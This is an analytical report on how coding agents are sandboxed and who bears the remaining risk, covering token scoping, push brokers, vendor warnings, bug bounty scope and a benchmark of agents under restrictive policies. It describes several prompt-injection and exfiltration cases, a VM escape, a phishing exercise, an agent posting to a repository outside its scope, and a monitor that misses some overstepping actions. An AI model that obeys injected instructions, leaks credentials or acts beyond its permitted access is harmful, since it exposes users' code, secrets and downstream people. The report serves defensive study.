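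Providers differ in what they do with that data afterwards. Some business customers have zero data retention, which means the provider doesn't keep their prompts and outputs. Anthropic's *Developing Enterprise Frontier Safeguards with our customers* (2026) explains that the company finds this hard to reconcile with security, because some misuse involves stolen customer credentials, which are difficult to detect without monitoring traffic for abnormal behaviour. Anthropic's scheme stores the data in cloud infrastructure that the customer controls. The company announced it on 1 September 2026, to be phased in from the autumn, and offers eligible customers zero retention on its Fable 5 and 5.1 models in the meantime.

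This changes who holds the stored copy, but the model still has to process whatever the agent sends. Cowork's move to the cloud has given the provider a larger role, because Anthropic's servers now process any local file that Claude opens. The move also protects other machines, because cloud sessions can't reach the user's home or company network.

### The case against inspecting traffic

A proxy that checks paths or credentials has to decrypt requests, and somebody has to write and maintain it. Anthropic's experience seems to count against building one. Across its products, the hypervisor (the software that runs virtual machines) and the system-call filters proved dependable, while its custom allowlist proxy failed. The company concludes that developers should be wary of custom components because established tools have survived far more attacks, although its fix was another custom proxy.

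Inspection also has practical drawbacks. The proxy can read every request it decrypts, including any credentials, which makes it a valuable target. Tools that accept only particular certificates stop working behind it, so devsandbox advises against using its proxy with them. Some common command-line tools can fail certificate checks in Claude Code's sandbox on macOS. For people who use an inspecting proxy, Anthropic suggests fixing this with a setting that weakens network isolation.

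Replacing Claude Code's built-in proxy with a custom one also stops Claude Code from applying its domain allow and deny lists, approval prompts and local-address checks to traffic through the new proxy. A developer who installs a proxy to check credentials could therefore remove the destination filter without noticing.

These are good reasons to be careful, but the Files API case is weak evidence against inspection. According to Anthropic, the proxy failed because its rule was too broad, not because of a coding error. A mature commercial proxy with the same rule would have forwarded the same upload. The standard components haven't held up perfectly since May either. The Hacker News' *Claude Cowork Flaw Could Let AI Agent Escape Its VM* (2026) reported in July that researchers had escaped Cowork's local virtual machine by combining a Linux kernel flaw with the way Anthropic shares the Mac's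 files. An attacker with that much control could presumably also tamper with a proxy inside the machine, which is a reason to put the check outside it where the design allows.

The drawbacks are also smaller for a model API than for web traffic in general. Anthropic's repair intercepts requests to only one service, so a tool that accepts only its own certificate for another service keeps working. A broker for model calls needs no extra certificate, and the team can build it from an established proxy such as Envoy, which already has a filter for adding credentials. The objection is stronger when a developer wants to inspect everything an agent sends, because each service identifies accounts differently and each added rule could introduce a mistake.

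## Keeping the authority to push outside the sandbox

A proxy that checks credentials can stop an agent from using a stranger's account, but not from making a harmful push to the developer's own repository, because that push carries the right credential. The third view addresses this by having the agent write the change inside the sandbox and a broker outside check and push it.

The broker can be a person. In the failing-test example, a developer could do this job by letting the agent work on a copy and then fetching the result. When agents work overnight or in large numbers, the broker has to be software. Most published designs are for GitHub, so what they can enforce depends partly on how GitHub grants access.

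### What a GitHub App installation grants

A GitHub App is an identity that lets software act on GitHub without a person's login. The account that installs an app chooses which repositories it may act on and approves its permissions, such as reading issues or writing code. To use this access, the app's operator signs a request with the app's private key and receives a temporary installation token.

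The operator can narrow the token in that request. GitHub accepts a list of up to 500 repositories and a list of permissions, neither of which can go beyond what the installation allows. If the operator leaves out both lists, the token covers every installed repository with every permission the app has. Either way, the token expires after an hour. But whoever holds the private key can keep requesting new tokens, so the key should stay outside the sandbox even if the tokens go in.

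GitHub uses a single permission, "contents", for commits, branches, releases and merges, and a token request has no field for naming a branch. An operator can therefore limit a token to one repository but not to one branch of it. The repository's own rules or a proxy have to enforce any branch limit.

An installation token might also give an agent more access than the person directing it has. Mistral's coding agent avoids this by using a different kind of token for work on repositories. According to Mistral AI's *GitHub repositories and permissions*, that token's access is limited to the narrower of the user's permissions and the app's.

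Many developers instead use a personal access token, which they create for their own account. claude-sandbox's *Authenticate with forges* recommends one that covers a single repository and expires in 7 to 30 days. It also advises against giving the token administrator rights, and against letting it change workflow files (which define GitHub's automated jobs) unless Claude needs to edit them. This is good advice, but the tool's login helpers don't enforce it. Even a token that follows it lasts for days, whereas an installation token expires after an hour.

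The token's scope matters because a sandbox can't distinguish a wanted push from an unwanted one made with the same token. If an injected instruction makes the agent add a back door to the fix, the push differs from a legitimate one only in its commits, and nothing in them shows whether the developer wanted the change. Stricter designs rely on a proxy to check which branch a push goes to, which files it changes and how large it is.

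### Four ways to let an agent push

In the simplest design, the developer creates a token for all their repositories and stores it in the sandbox where git can find it. When the agent pushes, git attaches the token, and GitHub checks that the token may write to that repository. Any other program in the sandbox can probably read the token too, including an install script from a package registry. If that script can send the token out, an attacker can keep pushing from another computer after the sandbox is gone, until the token expires or someone revokes it.

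A short-lived token for one repository limits where an agent can push and for how long. Ellipsis' *Permissions* describes this design in a commercial service for cloud agents. The service clones the repositories with a separate credential that never enters the sandbox, then requests an installation token for the agent that covers only those repositories and lasts an hour. By default the token has all the app's permissions on those repositories, but the user can reduce them. If the user allows only reading, GitHub refuses any push, so nothing in the sandbox can override the restriction. But an agent that has to return a fix needs write access, and its token works on any branch that the repository doesn't protect.

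Anthropic's *Beyond permission prompts* (2025) describes how Claude Code on the web keeps the GitHub token out of the sandbox. Git authenticates to a proxy with a credential made for that purpose. The proxy attaches the real token and forwards the request to GitHub only after it verifies the credential and checks, for example, that the push goes to the configured branch.

According to Anthropic's *Configure cloud environments*, the proxy accepts pushes only to the session's current working branch. Cloning, fetching and pull request operations work normally, and requests to GitHub's API can reach only the repositories attached to the session. If those pull request operations include merging, the agent could still merge a change into the main branch unless the repository's own rules block it. The developer also has to trust Anthropic, which stores the GitHub credentials encrypted on its own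 servers.

GitHub Agentic Workflows goes further by waiting until the agent has finished. It runs agents on GitHub Actions, GitHub's service for automated jobs such as tests. GitHub assumes that an agent will try to misuse even its legitimate channels, so the agent gets read access and can only record the changes it would like to make. GitHub's *Safe Outputs (Pull Requests)* sets out what happens next:

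1. The system exports the agent's commits as a patch, a file that describes the changes.
2. A separate job, which has permission to write, fetches the latest version of the repository.
3. That job applies the patch to a new branch and pushes the branch.
4. It opens a pull request, which by default is a draft.

The separate job enforces limits that the agent can't change. Unless the workflow's author raises them, a run can open only one pull request, with at most 100 files and about 1 MB of changes. The job also refuses patches to protected files, including dependency lists, agent instruction files and anything in the folder that holds workflow files. An attacker who controls the agent could otherwise edit these files to change what other people's machines install or what the next agent does.

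Another check scans for prompt injection, leaked secrets and malicious patches before anything reaches the repository. It uses an AI model, so a carefully written patch might fool it as well. The fixed limits are more dependable because they don't require judgement about what the code is for.

OpenClaw, another agent system, has a similar tool. The agent files a request to publish, and a gateway outside the sandbox pushes the session's branch and opens a draft pull request. As an added precaution, the gateway works out the repository and branch from its own records of the session. If it took them from the request, an injected instruction could make the agent name a different repository.

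### An example with forty repositories

Suppose a company installs an app with write access to code on 40 repositories, each with 10 unprotected branches. An attacker takes over one session in which the agent was supposed to fix a failing test.

| What the agent has | Repositories it can change | Existing branches it can change | Share of all branches |
|---|---|---|---|
| A token for the whole installation | 40 | 400 | 100% |
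| A token for one repository | 1 | 10 | 2.5% |
| A push limited to one branch | 1 | 1 | 0.25% |
| A separate job that opens a pull request | 1 | None, but it can add a new one | 0% |

Limiting the token to one repository removes push access to 390 of the 400 branches, and it only requires listing that repository in the token request. The branch limit removes access to nine more, but it requires running a proxy. A team whose tokens still cover a whole installation should therefore narrow the tokens before building anything.

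The nine branches may matter a lot despite being few, because one of them is the main branch, from which many companies release their software. If the company protects the main branch in every repository, the broad token can still change 360 branches, but not the 40 most important ones. Branch protection and narrow tokens therefore work well together.

The table covers only changes to code. A token for the whole installation can usually also read all 40 repositories, even if it can push to only one branch. None of these measures makes a takeover less likely.

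### The limits on GitHub's own agent

GitHub's Copilot cloud agent writes code and opens pull requests when asked. GitHub lets it push to a single branch, either the branch of the pull request where a user called it or a new one with a "copilot/" prefix, though the agent can't run git push itself. Any protections and required checks in the repository also apply to the agent.

GitHub also restricts what happens after the push. The agent opens a draft pull request, which it cannot mark as ready, approve or merge, so a human has to review and merge the change. The person who requested the work can't approve it, because that would let them bypass a rule requiring a second person's approval. By default, automated jobs don't run on the agent's code until someone with write access reviews it and clicks a button to start them.

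Only people with write access can start the agent, and it never sees comments from anyone else. Teams can also run it automatically in response to events, but it ignores events from people without write access unless the team decides otherwise.

A team can relax some of these limits, including the approval for automated jobs. But GitHub evidently doesn't think a narrow token is enough for its own agent, since it also controls who starts the work, where the result goes and what the result can trigger.

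### What a narrow token still allows

Pyry Haulos develops Airut, a system that lets people give Claude Code tasks by email or Slack. His experience suggests that these extra controls are necessary. Haulos explains in *Why You (Probably) Should Not Give Your Agent GitHub Access* that he had already built a proxy that limited the agent to certain repositories, hid the real token and rejected any credential from another account. He still found two problems that a narrow token doesn't solve.

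The first is that a push can start automated jobs. These run on GitHub's machines, outside the sandbox, with an unrestricted network connection and access to the repository's secrets, so an agent that can influence a job can run code with more access than it has itself. Haulos closed this route by extending his sandbox to GitHub Actions.

He learned of the second problem when he had Claude attack the sandbox every night as a test. Claude's token covered two repositories, but Claude posted an issue (a public report or request) in a third. Claude blamed the app's installation, which covered the whole organisation. Haulos traced the cause to a general GitHub rule that lets any logged-in user, including an app, open an issue in any public repository. An agent under an attacker's control could put private code in such an issue for anyone to read.

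His proxy had missed this because it checked requests by their address, and one of GitHub's interfaces uses the same address for every repository. Blocking that interface would have stopped the agent from listing pull requests or checking test results, since GitHub's command-line tool depends on it. The proxy now inspects the contents of requests and rejects any that target a repository outside the permitted set. Haulos acknowledges that rules written for one service take work to maintain and may contain exploitable bugs.

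The table therefore understates the reach of the one-repository token in the forty-repository example. An agent holding that token can change code in only one repository but can send text to every public repository on GitHub. Anthropic's proxy should prevent this, since it limits API requests to the attached repositories. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, the agent can't post anything directly unless the workflow's author adds a way to do so. Haulos also thinks that many teams will accept this risk and may be right to, because most probably have bigger security gaps to fix first.

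### Who can start the agent

Anthropic's Claude Code GitHub Action runs Claude Code as an automated job when, for example, someone opens an issue. By default, the app behind it can read and write code, issues, pull requests, discussions and workflow files. Anthropic relied on a check that let only people with write access to the repository start the job.

*Poisoning Claude Code* (RyotaK, 2026) describes how an outsider could get past this check. The check let through any GitHub App, on the assumption that a repository's administrators had chosen to install it. But the rule that Haulos ran into also lets a stranger's app open an issue in a public repository. The same rule that allowed private data to get out in Airut's case could therefore let an attacker send instructions to an agent that had permission to change the code.

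Anthropic used the action in its own repositories, including the one that holds the action's source code, so an attacker could have changed that code and reached every project that depended on it. RyotaK reported the flaw on 12 January 2026. Anthropic fixed it four days later and rated its severity 7.8 out of 10. He also found that Anthropic's example configuration for sorting new issues let anyone start the agent, and many projects had copied it. On 17 February attackers exploited a similar misconfiguration in the repository of Cline, another coding agent.

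The flaw came from a mistake in who could direct an agent with the app's permissions, not from the permissions themselves, which Anthropic had chosen deliberately. Anyone who can start an agent and supply its instructions effectively has the agent's write access, so a list of accepted risks should name those people as well as the token's scope.

A broker needs the same check, since it will carry out requests for whoever controls the agent. It would still have reduced the damage in this case. The job's environment contained what an attacker needed to obtain the app's token, which would have let them push directly. If that material had been in a separate job, as it is in GitHub Agentic Workflows, the attacker could only have proposed changes.

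### Whether review can do the broker's job

Developers who accept push access can reasonably reply that a push to a side branch doesn't change the product, because somebody still has to merge it. Branch protection can require an approval and passing tests before the merge, and the team can restore an earlier version from git if a bad change gets through. On this view, the broker adds complexity to guard against something the team's normal process already catches.

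They can also point to work that brokers prevent. If the test fails because a library is out of date, the fix is to edit the list of dependencies, which GitHub Agentic Workflows protects by default. The pull requests it opens don't start the project's automated tests, so a reviewer may see a change that nobody has tested independently. GitHub's *Triggering CI* explains how to start the tests by supplying a second token that can write to the repository. The agent also can't push a fix, see whether the tests pass and try again in the same run, because the push happens after the agent has finished.

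The objection is weaker against a proxy that checks which branch the agent is pushing to. Claude Code on the web can watch a pull request and push a fix to the same branch when a test fails or a reviewer comments. The developer can't have the agent push elsewhere, but a task like fixing a failing test doesn't require that.

Review works best when the change is small, the main branch is protected, and pushes to other branches don't start jobs with access to secrets. If the token also covers only one repository, the remaining risk is mostly a bad commit awaiting review. A broker would reduce that risk only slightly, so a small team could reasonably decide not to run one.

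But review can't stop anything that happens before it. An automated job may run as soon as the push arrives. If the agent pushes a production password to a public repository, someone may copy it before the reviewer looks, and deleting the branch won't undo that. Someone who steals the token doesn't have to open a pull request. Permission to write code also covers merging, so on an unprotected repository the agent could merge its own change.

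Review can also fail to catch a malicious change. Microsoft describes an issue, disguised as an ordinary feature request, that got an AI agent to propose a documentation change containing hidden malicious code. The issue's author didn't need write access because the agent had tools for reading files and opening pull requests. Microsoft believes the attacker was testing the method on a copy of a well-known project. Once the agent had opened the pull request, the code would reach the site's visitors if someone decided to merge it.

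That case also counts against relying on a broker alone, since a broker would probably have opened the same pull request. A broker still needs reviewers, but it adds protection against harm they never see, such as a stolen token or a push to a different repository.

For the same reason, teams should check the rules that keep an agent from approving its own work. According to GitHub's *Security Best Practices*, GitHub Actions cannot approve or merge pull requests, but GitHub's instructions for pull requests mention an organisation setting called "Allow GitHub Actions to create and approve pull requests". A team that relies on human approval should check whether that setting is on and test what its jobs can do.

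A team can also weaken a broker without removing it, by giving the agent direct write permission. GitHub warns that its agentic workflows allow this, and that writes made this way lose some of the protections of the separate job that normally makes them. A stricter mode refuses such permissions when the team builds the workflow. For sensitive operations, GitHub suggests a rule that pauses the separate job until a designated person approves it.

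Teams can use different designs for different tasks. In a tutorial for NVIDIA's OpenShell sandbox, a push first fails under the default policy, and the owner then grants access to the specific repository. In GitHub Agentic Workflows, an author who expects fixes to the dependency list can have the job push them to a branch and open an issue asking someone to review them.

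## Leaving the remaining risk to users and operators

In the fourth view, the sandbox's vendor supplies a boundary and warns people about what it won't stop, and the operator, who configures the agent, is responsible for the remaining risk. The vendor leaves this risk to the operator because it doesn't know enough about each project to decide, for example, whether an agent should be free to edit the dependency list. A developer working alone is both operator and user, while in a company an administrator may set the limits for everyone else.

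### The case for letting operators decide

Anthropic tells people who deploy its agents that not every deployment needs maximum security, because a developer on a laptop has different requirements from a company that processes customers' data. If the vendor imposed the same limits on both, either the developer would lose access they could safely use or the company would get too little protection. The vendor also doesn't know which folders hold sensitive data or which internal servers a company trusts. In the failing-test example, only the developer knows whether the repository holds a hobby project or the code for a payment system.

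Operators can also enforce their decisions. Anthropic lets administrators require Claude Code's sandbox, stop the program from starting without it, and set a list of allowed domains that developers can't extend. NVIDIA recommends company-wide denylists that block an action even if a user approves it. The fourth view is much stronger when operators enforce their decisions this way, because the outcome doesn't depend on what a busy user approves.

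But the argument applies only to decisions that depend on the operator's knowledge. The vendor knows far better than operators do how its proxy checks a hostname, or which credential files its default settings leave readable. If each operator has to learn about such weaknesses from a warning and then fix them, each repeats work the vendor could have done once for everyone.

### What the warnings ask people to do

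Anthropic makes Claude Code's users responsible for allowing only trusted domains, and warns that allowing a broad domain such as github.com can enable data exfiltration. It is hard to call such a domain trusted, because attackers can have GitHub accounts too. For stronger protection, Anthropic suggests running a custom proxy that decrypts and inspects traffic, but few people would set one up for a task as small as fixing one failing test.

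Other exposures come from defaults the user may never have considered. Claude Code's sandbox is off until someone turns it on. Even then, commands can read credential files elsewhere on the computer unless the user lists the ones to protect. Settings can also interact in ways that are hard to foresee. If a user avoids repeated permission prompts by adding a rule that allows the download tool curl, Claude can also retry a failed curl command outside the sandbox without asking.

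The wording of such warnings also matters. In November 2025, Anthropic promised in its documentation that the sandbox would keep a system secure even after a successful prompt injection, and that commands could not send data to an attacker's server. Further down the same page, it warned about exfiltration through github.com. Anyone who read only the top of the page would have thought the risk they were accepting was much smaller than it was. By October 2026, Anthropic was describing the sandbox as "not a complete isolation boundary".

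Codex has a safer default. According to OpenAI's *Agent internet access*, its cloud tasks have full internet access during set-up but none once the agent takes over, unless the user enables it. OpenAI illustrates the danger with a GitHub issue containing instructions for Codex to run a script that sends the latest commit message to a stranger's server. It advises users to allow only the domains and request methods they need, and always to review the agent's output and work log. But it also offers a ready-made list of 71 domains, including google.com, azure.com and github.com. A user who picks that list relies on OpenAI's judgement about what developers commonly need, but still bears the risk.

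The most practical of these warnings is in Docker's *Workspace trust*, which advises developers to treat an agent's changes like a pull request from an untrusted contributor. It names the kinds of files that can run automatically and gives the command for listing git hooks. It also says that putting the agent on a separate branch is convenient but protects nothing, since the agent still has the whole repository. A developer who reads this knows what to check and when, but has to do it after every session.

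NVIDIA's guidance leaves users responsible for inaccurate or manipulated output, in one sentence on scope that gives no argument. The exclusion makes sense for ordinary mistakes, since no sandbox can tell whether a fix is correct. It is harder to justify for manipulated output, because a back door in the code the agent writes may be what the attacker wanted. NVIDIA also warns that people who face constant approval requests start approving them out of habit, so it has reason to doubt that users will review the output carefully.

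### How vulnerability programmes draw the line

A vulnerability programme's scope rules indicate where the vendor thinks its responsibility ends. In 2024, Willison noted in *OpenAI Public Bug Bounty* that OpenAI's rules explained its Python sandbox better than the official documentation did. Running code inside that sandbox was an intended feature, so a researcher had to show that code had run outside it.

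The companies treat prompt injection differently. Anthropic's policy of 7 May 2026 has no separate rule for injection that leads to data loss, but it excludes social engineering and issues with the content of a model's responses, such as jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safety rules). In March, OpenAI (2026) opened a programme for safety problems that may not count as security flaws, including attacks in which someone else's text hijacks a user's agent. Google's programme for its AI products, started in October 2025, covers rogue actions and the exfiltration of sensitive data, according to Infosecurity Magazine's *Google Launches AI Bug Bounty with $30,000 Top Reward*. GitHub's rules for its Copilot products are the most detailed.

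| Company | Prompt injection that leads to data loss | Behaviour it treats as intended, known or the user's choice |
|---|---|---|
| Anthropic | No specific rule | In auto-accept mode, Claude Code edits a file that other software then runs |
| OpenAI | Eligible if the attack works at least 50% of the time | Code running inside the Python sandbox (2024 rules) |
| Google | Eligible in general | Exfiltration through the browser agent in its coding tool Antigravity, a "known issue" in November 2025 |
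| GitHub | Eligible if it has a concrete security impact, such as exposing another repository's data | The agent reads its assigned repository, or a user accepts a bad suggestion |

GitHub also gives the fullest defence of its line. *Raising the bar* argues that when a victim has to engage with an attacker's content, "the security boundary is the user's decision to trust that content." Its examples include cloning a malicious repository and asking an AI tool to analyse untrusted code. This treats trust as all or nothing. A developer who installs a library to run a failing test has decided to run its code, but hasn't agreed to let its README direct the agent. People also use AI tools to find out whether code deserves their trust, when they haven't yet made the decision GitHub relies on.

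GitHub's Copilot rules are more careful than its general argument. A report is eligible if the coding agent reaches a repository, secret or network resource outside its assignment, or if its changes enter a protected branch without the required review. Under these rules, an injection that sent private code to a blocked server would probably count, but one that sent it to an allowed server might not, even though the owner's loss would be the same.

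OpenAI's 50% threshold helps its staff reproduce reports, but it would be a poor measure of acceptable risk. If an attacker plants an instruction in a popular library and 1,000 agents read it, an attack that works 5% of the time succeeds about 50 times. OpenAI also excludes some flaws for reasons unrelated to their effect. In February 2026, the Zero Day Initiative, which passes vulnerability reports to vendors, told the company about a way out of a Codex sandbox. OpenAI reproduced the behaviour but rejected the report in April, saying the flaw was not in the default Codex product. The flaw was just as dangerous for people who weren't using the defaults.

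A vendor can list a risk as a known issue and still intend to fix it, as the Antigravity entry shows. Willison (2025) reported that Google was working on fixes for the attacks it had listed, which also included running code through prompt injection. Google had not declared the risk to be the user's, but users carried it in the meantime.

GitHub's *Ineligible submissions* separates features that work as intended from low risks that GitHub accepts to keep the product usable. For example, GitHub deliberately gives users full control of the temporary machines that run their automated jobs. To improve its users' experience, it has also accepted that outsiders can find out whether an email address belongs to an account. GitHub accepted that risk on its users' behalf, since the owners of those addresses had no part in the decision.

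### What the approval figures show

Claude Code originally let the agent read files freely but asked users before it wrote a file, ran a command or used the network. Anthropic found that users approved about 93% of these requests and paid less attention to each one as the number of requests grew.

The 93% approval rate doesn't by itself prove that users were inattentive, because most requests are probably harmless and a careful reader would approve nearly all of them too. If one request in 1,000 were dangerous, a perfect reviewer would approve 99.9%. The overall rate doesn't show how many of the dangerous requests people approved, which is the number that matters. Until a vendor knows that number, it shouldn't treat an approval as evidence that the user understood the risk.

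The sandbox cut requests by 84% in Anthropic's internal use. A user who once answered 100 requests would now answer 16, which should leave more attention for each. In effect, the user has accepted the other 84 actions in advance by accepting the boundary. That could be a better decision than 84 hurried ones, provided the user knows what the boundary permits. A user who doesn't know that sandboxed commands can read credential files is no better informed than before and has fewer chances to notice a problem.

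Experienced users let Claude act without asking for approval about twice as often as new users do, but they also interrupt it more often. Anthropic takes this to mean that experienced users step in when the agent goes off track instead of checking every step. This is a sensible way to catch an agent pursuing the wrong fix. It works less well against exfiltration, because a single request can send out a password before anyone can react.

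Anthropic has since taken back some of the reviewing with Claude Code's auto mode, in which a second model judges the agent's actions in place of the user. The second model blocks about 0.4% of harmless commands and misses about 17% of the actions in which the agent oversteps its task. That miss rate is high, but it is published, so people who turn on auto mode can take it into account, whereas people who approve commands themselves rarely know how much they miss.

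In Anthropic's phishing exercise, a deceived employee ran a researcher's prompt, and the attack succeeded in 24 of 25 runs. That figure measures Claude's behaviour, but the exercise also shows how little a person's consent may cover. The employee agreed to run what looked like a colleague's routine instructions, and presumably did not know that one step would send cloud credentials to an outside address. Anthropic comments that a human contractor given that script would have done the same.

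The exercise also put people at risk who had not agreed to it. When staff shared the working prompt on the company's Slack, someone pointed out that some internal agents read Slack and might follow the prompt. The team added a marker to the thread so they would notice if an agent did.

Scope rules are evidently a poor guide to which risks matter. Anthropic counts the phishing exercise as one of the two incidents that taught it the most, though under its rules an outside researcher who reported a similar attack would probably have earned nothing. The other incident was the Cowork exfiltration, which used a weakness that Anthropic had earlier wrongly dismissed as out of scope.

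### Matching isolation to the user's judgement

Anthropic concludes that the strength of isolation should depend on how well the user can oversee the agent. The average Claude Code user is a developer who can read shell commands and already installs packages from strangers several times a week, so asking for approval has some chance of working. Anthropic doesn't think Cowork's less technical users should have to judge a command that finds and deletes files. For them it recommends an always-on boundary, with no exceptions that take expertise to approve. A vendor that misjudges its users will either slow experts down unnecessarily or leave less technical users with decisions they can't make.

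This improves on the simple version of the fourth view, because the vendor has to ask whether people can do a job before giving it to them. But people who are able to do the job also have to pay attention. The employee in the phishing exercise worked for the company that makes Claude Code, and skill with shell commands wouldn't have helped unless they had read the prompt closely. An expert may well do worse on the fortieth request of the afternoon than a novice does on the first. Anthropic also expects oversight to get harder as agents write more ambitious commands and users run several agents at once.

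A vendor can design only for a product's typical user, but some people who use Claude Code can't understand the commands they approve. Operators can correct for this. For example, a company might let its senior engineers approve new domains and limit everyone else to a fixed list.

Stronger isolation can also make the operator's job harder. Companies often run software that watches employees' computers for signs of an attack, and Cowork's virtual machine kept that software out. Anthropic offers event logs that administrators can retrieve afterwards, but admits that these aren't equivalent to live monitoring. A company that relies on live monitoring would therefore carry the remaining risk and be less able to detect an attack.

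### When a warning transfers responsibility

A warning can transfer responsibility to someone only if they could act differently because of it. They have to see it before they decide, understand what it means for their own project, and have a practical way to remove the risk. They also need authority over whatever might be lost.

Codex's internet setting does well on this test because access is off by default, the warning is on the page that explains how to enable it, and users who don't need the internet can leave it off. Docker's advice on git hooks also gives the reader something specific to do. GitHub's rule that "Copilot proposes; you decide" is fair when Copilot describes a change and the user accepts it, but less fair when the harmful part of the change is hard to see.

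Claude Code's default access to credential files is harder to justify. Users who never open the documentation haven't chosen to accept the risk, so the warning there mainly shows that Anthropic knew about the exposure. Anthropic could block the best-known locations by default, as claude-sandbox does for most of them, and let users unblock files when a command needs them.

Vendors sometimes don't warn users at all. The researcher Aonan Guan showed that attackers could use prompt injection to steal keys and tokens from agents that run in GitHub's automated jobs. According to The Next Web's *Anthropic, Google, and Microsoft paid AI agent bug bounties, then kept quiet*, Anthropic paid him $100, GitHub paid $500, and Google paid an undisclosed amount. None of them published an advisory, so people running older versions didn't know they were exposed and could hardly have accepted the risk. By contrast,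 Anthropic's policy says it may pay $100 for reports that lead it to document a risk, which at least encourages researchers to bring such risks to users' attention.

Even a well-informed user can't accept every risk, because some fall on other people. A developer may be willing to lose their own code, but they can't accept the risk for customers whose records are in the repository, or for people who later install a package containing the agent's malicious commit.

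Vendors can fairly reply that they can't foresee every use of their products. If no warning ever transferred responsibility, they would have a reason to remove settings that operators need, such as the list of allowed domains. In the failing-test example, if the vendor clearly warns the developer that the agent can read everything in the project folder, and the developer leaves a production password there anyway, the developer has accepted that risk. But the developer wouldn't have accepted the risk of a leak that happened because the sandbox never started. By default, Claude Code runs commands without a sandbox when required software is missing, and a developer who had turned the sandbox on would reasonably assume it was running.

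## How much work is lost when a route is closed

The four views differ partly over facts. Developers who leave a route open say the agent can't work without it, while supporters of narrower access say it could work with less. Anyone can check this by closing the route and seeing which tasks fail. Little such evidence existed until recently, because most benchmarks test coding agents in sandboxes with few restrictions.

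### Twelve agents under three policies

*Permission Denied* (Davidovich, Amar and colleagues, 2026) tested 12 coding agents on the 89 tasks of Terminal-Bench 2.1, a benchmark of command-line work such as compiling software and repairing a git repository. Each agent was a model paired with the program that runs it, such as Claude Opus 5 with Claude Code. Each agent attempted every task three times under each of three policies.

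The first policy is open, so the agent has administrator rights, can contact any address and can write anywhere. The second removes only the administrator rights. The strictest, whose restrictions correspond to NIST security controls, also stops the agent from regaining those rights and lets it write only to its workspace, temporary folders and caches. The agent can still read everything else. A proxy allows only the agent vendor's address and a fixed list of 205 domains, adapted from the default list for Claude Code on the web. The researchers added no domains to suit particular tasks.

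Before each run, automatic probes checked that the sandbox blocked what it should, including workarounds such as nested shells and raw network addresses, and that permitted operations still worked. If a required probe failed, the researchers discarded the attempt and started a new sandbox, so a broken sandbox couldn't count as an agent's failure. The researchers didn't tell the agents about the restrictions, which appeared as ordinary errors.

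| Policy | Success on all 89 tasks | Success on the 82 solvable tasks | Timeouts on those 82 | Refused operations |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Open | 74% | 72.5% | 12.0% | 0 |
| No administrator rights | 61% | 66.9% | 14.5% | 482 |
| Strictest | 59% | 65.1% | 16.4% | 5,800 |

The first column of results shows the 12 agents' average success rate. The 82 solvable tasks are those for which the researchers found a solution that obeys the strictest policy. The refusal counts include only runs with complete logs, so the true totals are higher.

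Losing administrator rights accounts for about 12 of the 14 points lost on the full set. All the other restrictions together, including the network filter, account for about two. These figures don't isolate the filter's effect, because several restrictions changed at once and a task that already failed without administrator rights couldn't fail again. But they give little support for leaving the whole network open because the agent needs a few services.

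The averages hide large differences between agents. Under the strictest policy, Grok 4.5 lost only 7.1 points but cost 167% more to run, while Claude Sonnet 5 lost 18.3 points and cost 21% more. A team that measured only completed tasks would miss most of the policy's effect on Grok's users.

About a third of the strictest runs with complete logs met at least one refusal, and runs that hit the network filter hit it 10.5 times on average. These figures are not a violation rate, because the agents didn't know the rules and package installers retry a blocked address automatically. Davidovich and colleagues say they can't distinguish a deliberate retry from an automatic one.

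### When a failure shows that a route is necessary

To find out which tasks were still possible, the researchers replayed the benchmark's own solutions under the strictest policy. Fifty worked unchanged. For another 32 tasks, the researchers wrote new solutions that stayed within the limits. The remaining seven were impossible. Six require writing to a protected location, and the seventh needs a file available only from Hugging Face, which isn't on the allowlist.

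The official solutions used 30 domains, 21 of which were not on the allowlist, but the network filter alone made only one task impossible. The other files were available from permitted sites, and some downloads were unnecessary. In two DNA tasks, for example, the official solution installed tools that only printed diagnostic information. A developer who built an allowlist by recording the domains that working solutions contacted would have added all 21, nearly all of them unnecessarily.

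A route can also seem more necessary than it is, because agents sometimes fail without it even when they could have finished the task another way. In a separate test, GPT-5.6 Luna completed an image-classification task in 90% of runs with all routes open and 29% under the strictest policy, although a permitted solution existed. When a route was blocked, it usually tried to rebuild the missing tools or find substitute data. Across all the agents, most of the extra failures were timeouts or wrong answers. Adding a sentence to the instructions about where to find permitted copies might have prevented some of these failures, so the study may overstate the loss for teams that tell their agents about the limits.

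The benchmark's checks were sometimes wrong too. On one database task, the success rate under the strictest policy rose from 0% to 80.6% once the check also covered the folder where agents were allowed to build. On the Hugging Face task, the agent passed 13 runs without doing the work because the check tested only whether it submitted the right number.

The study measures how much work is lost under restrictions, but not how much protection they give. Its list of allowed addresses includes api.anthropic.com, github.com and every address under amazonaws.com, so an agent could still upload files to a stranger's account. None of the policies closes the route to the model or takes away a push token. The results are therefore strong evidence against an open network, but the study did not test the case for keeping those two routes open.

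### Closing a route partway through a task

An agent may need a route for only part of its task. By default, OpenAI's Codex cloud gives internet access only to the set-up scripts. In the failing-test example, a script could install the libraries before the agent reads their README files. The agent then couldn't contact a stranger's server, even if a README contained a hidden instruction to do so.

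The set-up stage is still exposed, because a malicious install script can send out whatever it can read while the network is open. And if the test fails because a library is out of date, the agent can't download a newer version, so someone has to change the set-up or enable network access. OpenAI says finding the right domains to allow may take some trial and error.

Sandlock's supervising program can detect when the test runner starts during a run and withdraw the network access that the installation needed. Wang and Zheng warn that hostile code can rename a program, so recognising a command by name isn't a security boundary by itself.

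Sandlock can also run the separate stages that Wang and Zheng propose, connected by a pipe that passes one program's output to the next. The stage that reads untrusted content has no network access, and the stage with network access doesn't receive that content directly. But the first stage can still influence the second through the pipe. In the failing-test example, a malicious library could write instructions into the test output, which the model has to read.

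Wang and Zheng add that Sandlock enforces the division its user specifies but does not prove that a stage can work without the access it is denied. Their tests show that the restrictions hold and that common tools such as pytest run under them, but don't measure how many tasks an agent completes under such a division.

### Cowork's change of architecture

A restriction can also make a product less reliable, which is why Anthropic moved Cowork's agent loop, the program that calls the model, out of the virtual machine. Claude can now help the user find the fault when the machine fails to start, which it couldn't do when the loop ran inside.

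Anthropic argues that this change had minimal security impact because the virtual machine still controls the files and network available to code that the agent runs. This is a good argument about that code, but it applies less to the loop, which now has access that the virtual machine doesn't limit. Anthropic also supports its claim by reasoning about the design rather than by comparing attacks before and after the change.

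Anthropic also moved local MCP servers, which are programs on the user's computer that give Claude extra tools, out of the sandbox. Inside it, they were harder to audit, and updates to the sandbox could break them. Some also had to run outside because they worked with other programs on the computer, such as databases. Only this last reason makes it necessary to run a server outside. For the servers it doesn't apply to, Anthropic chose easier maintenance over isolation and left administrators to decide which ones to allow.

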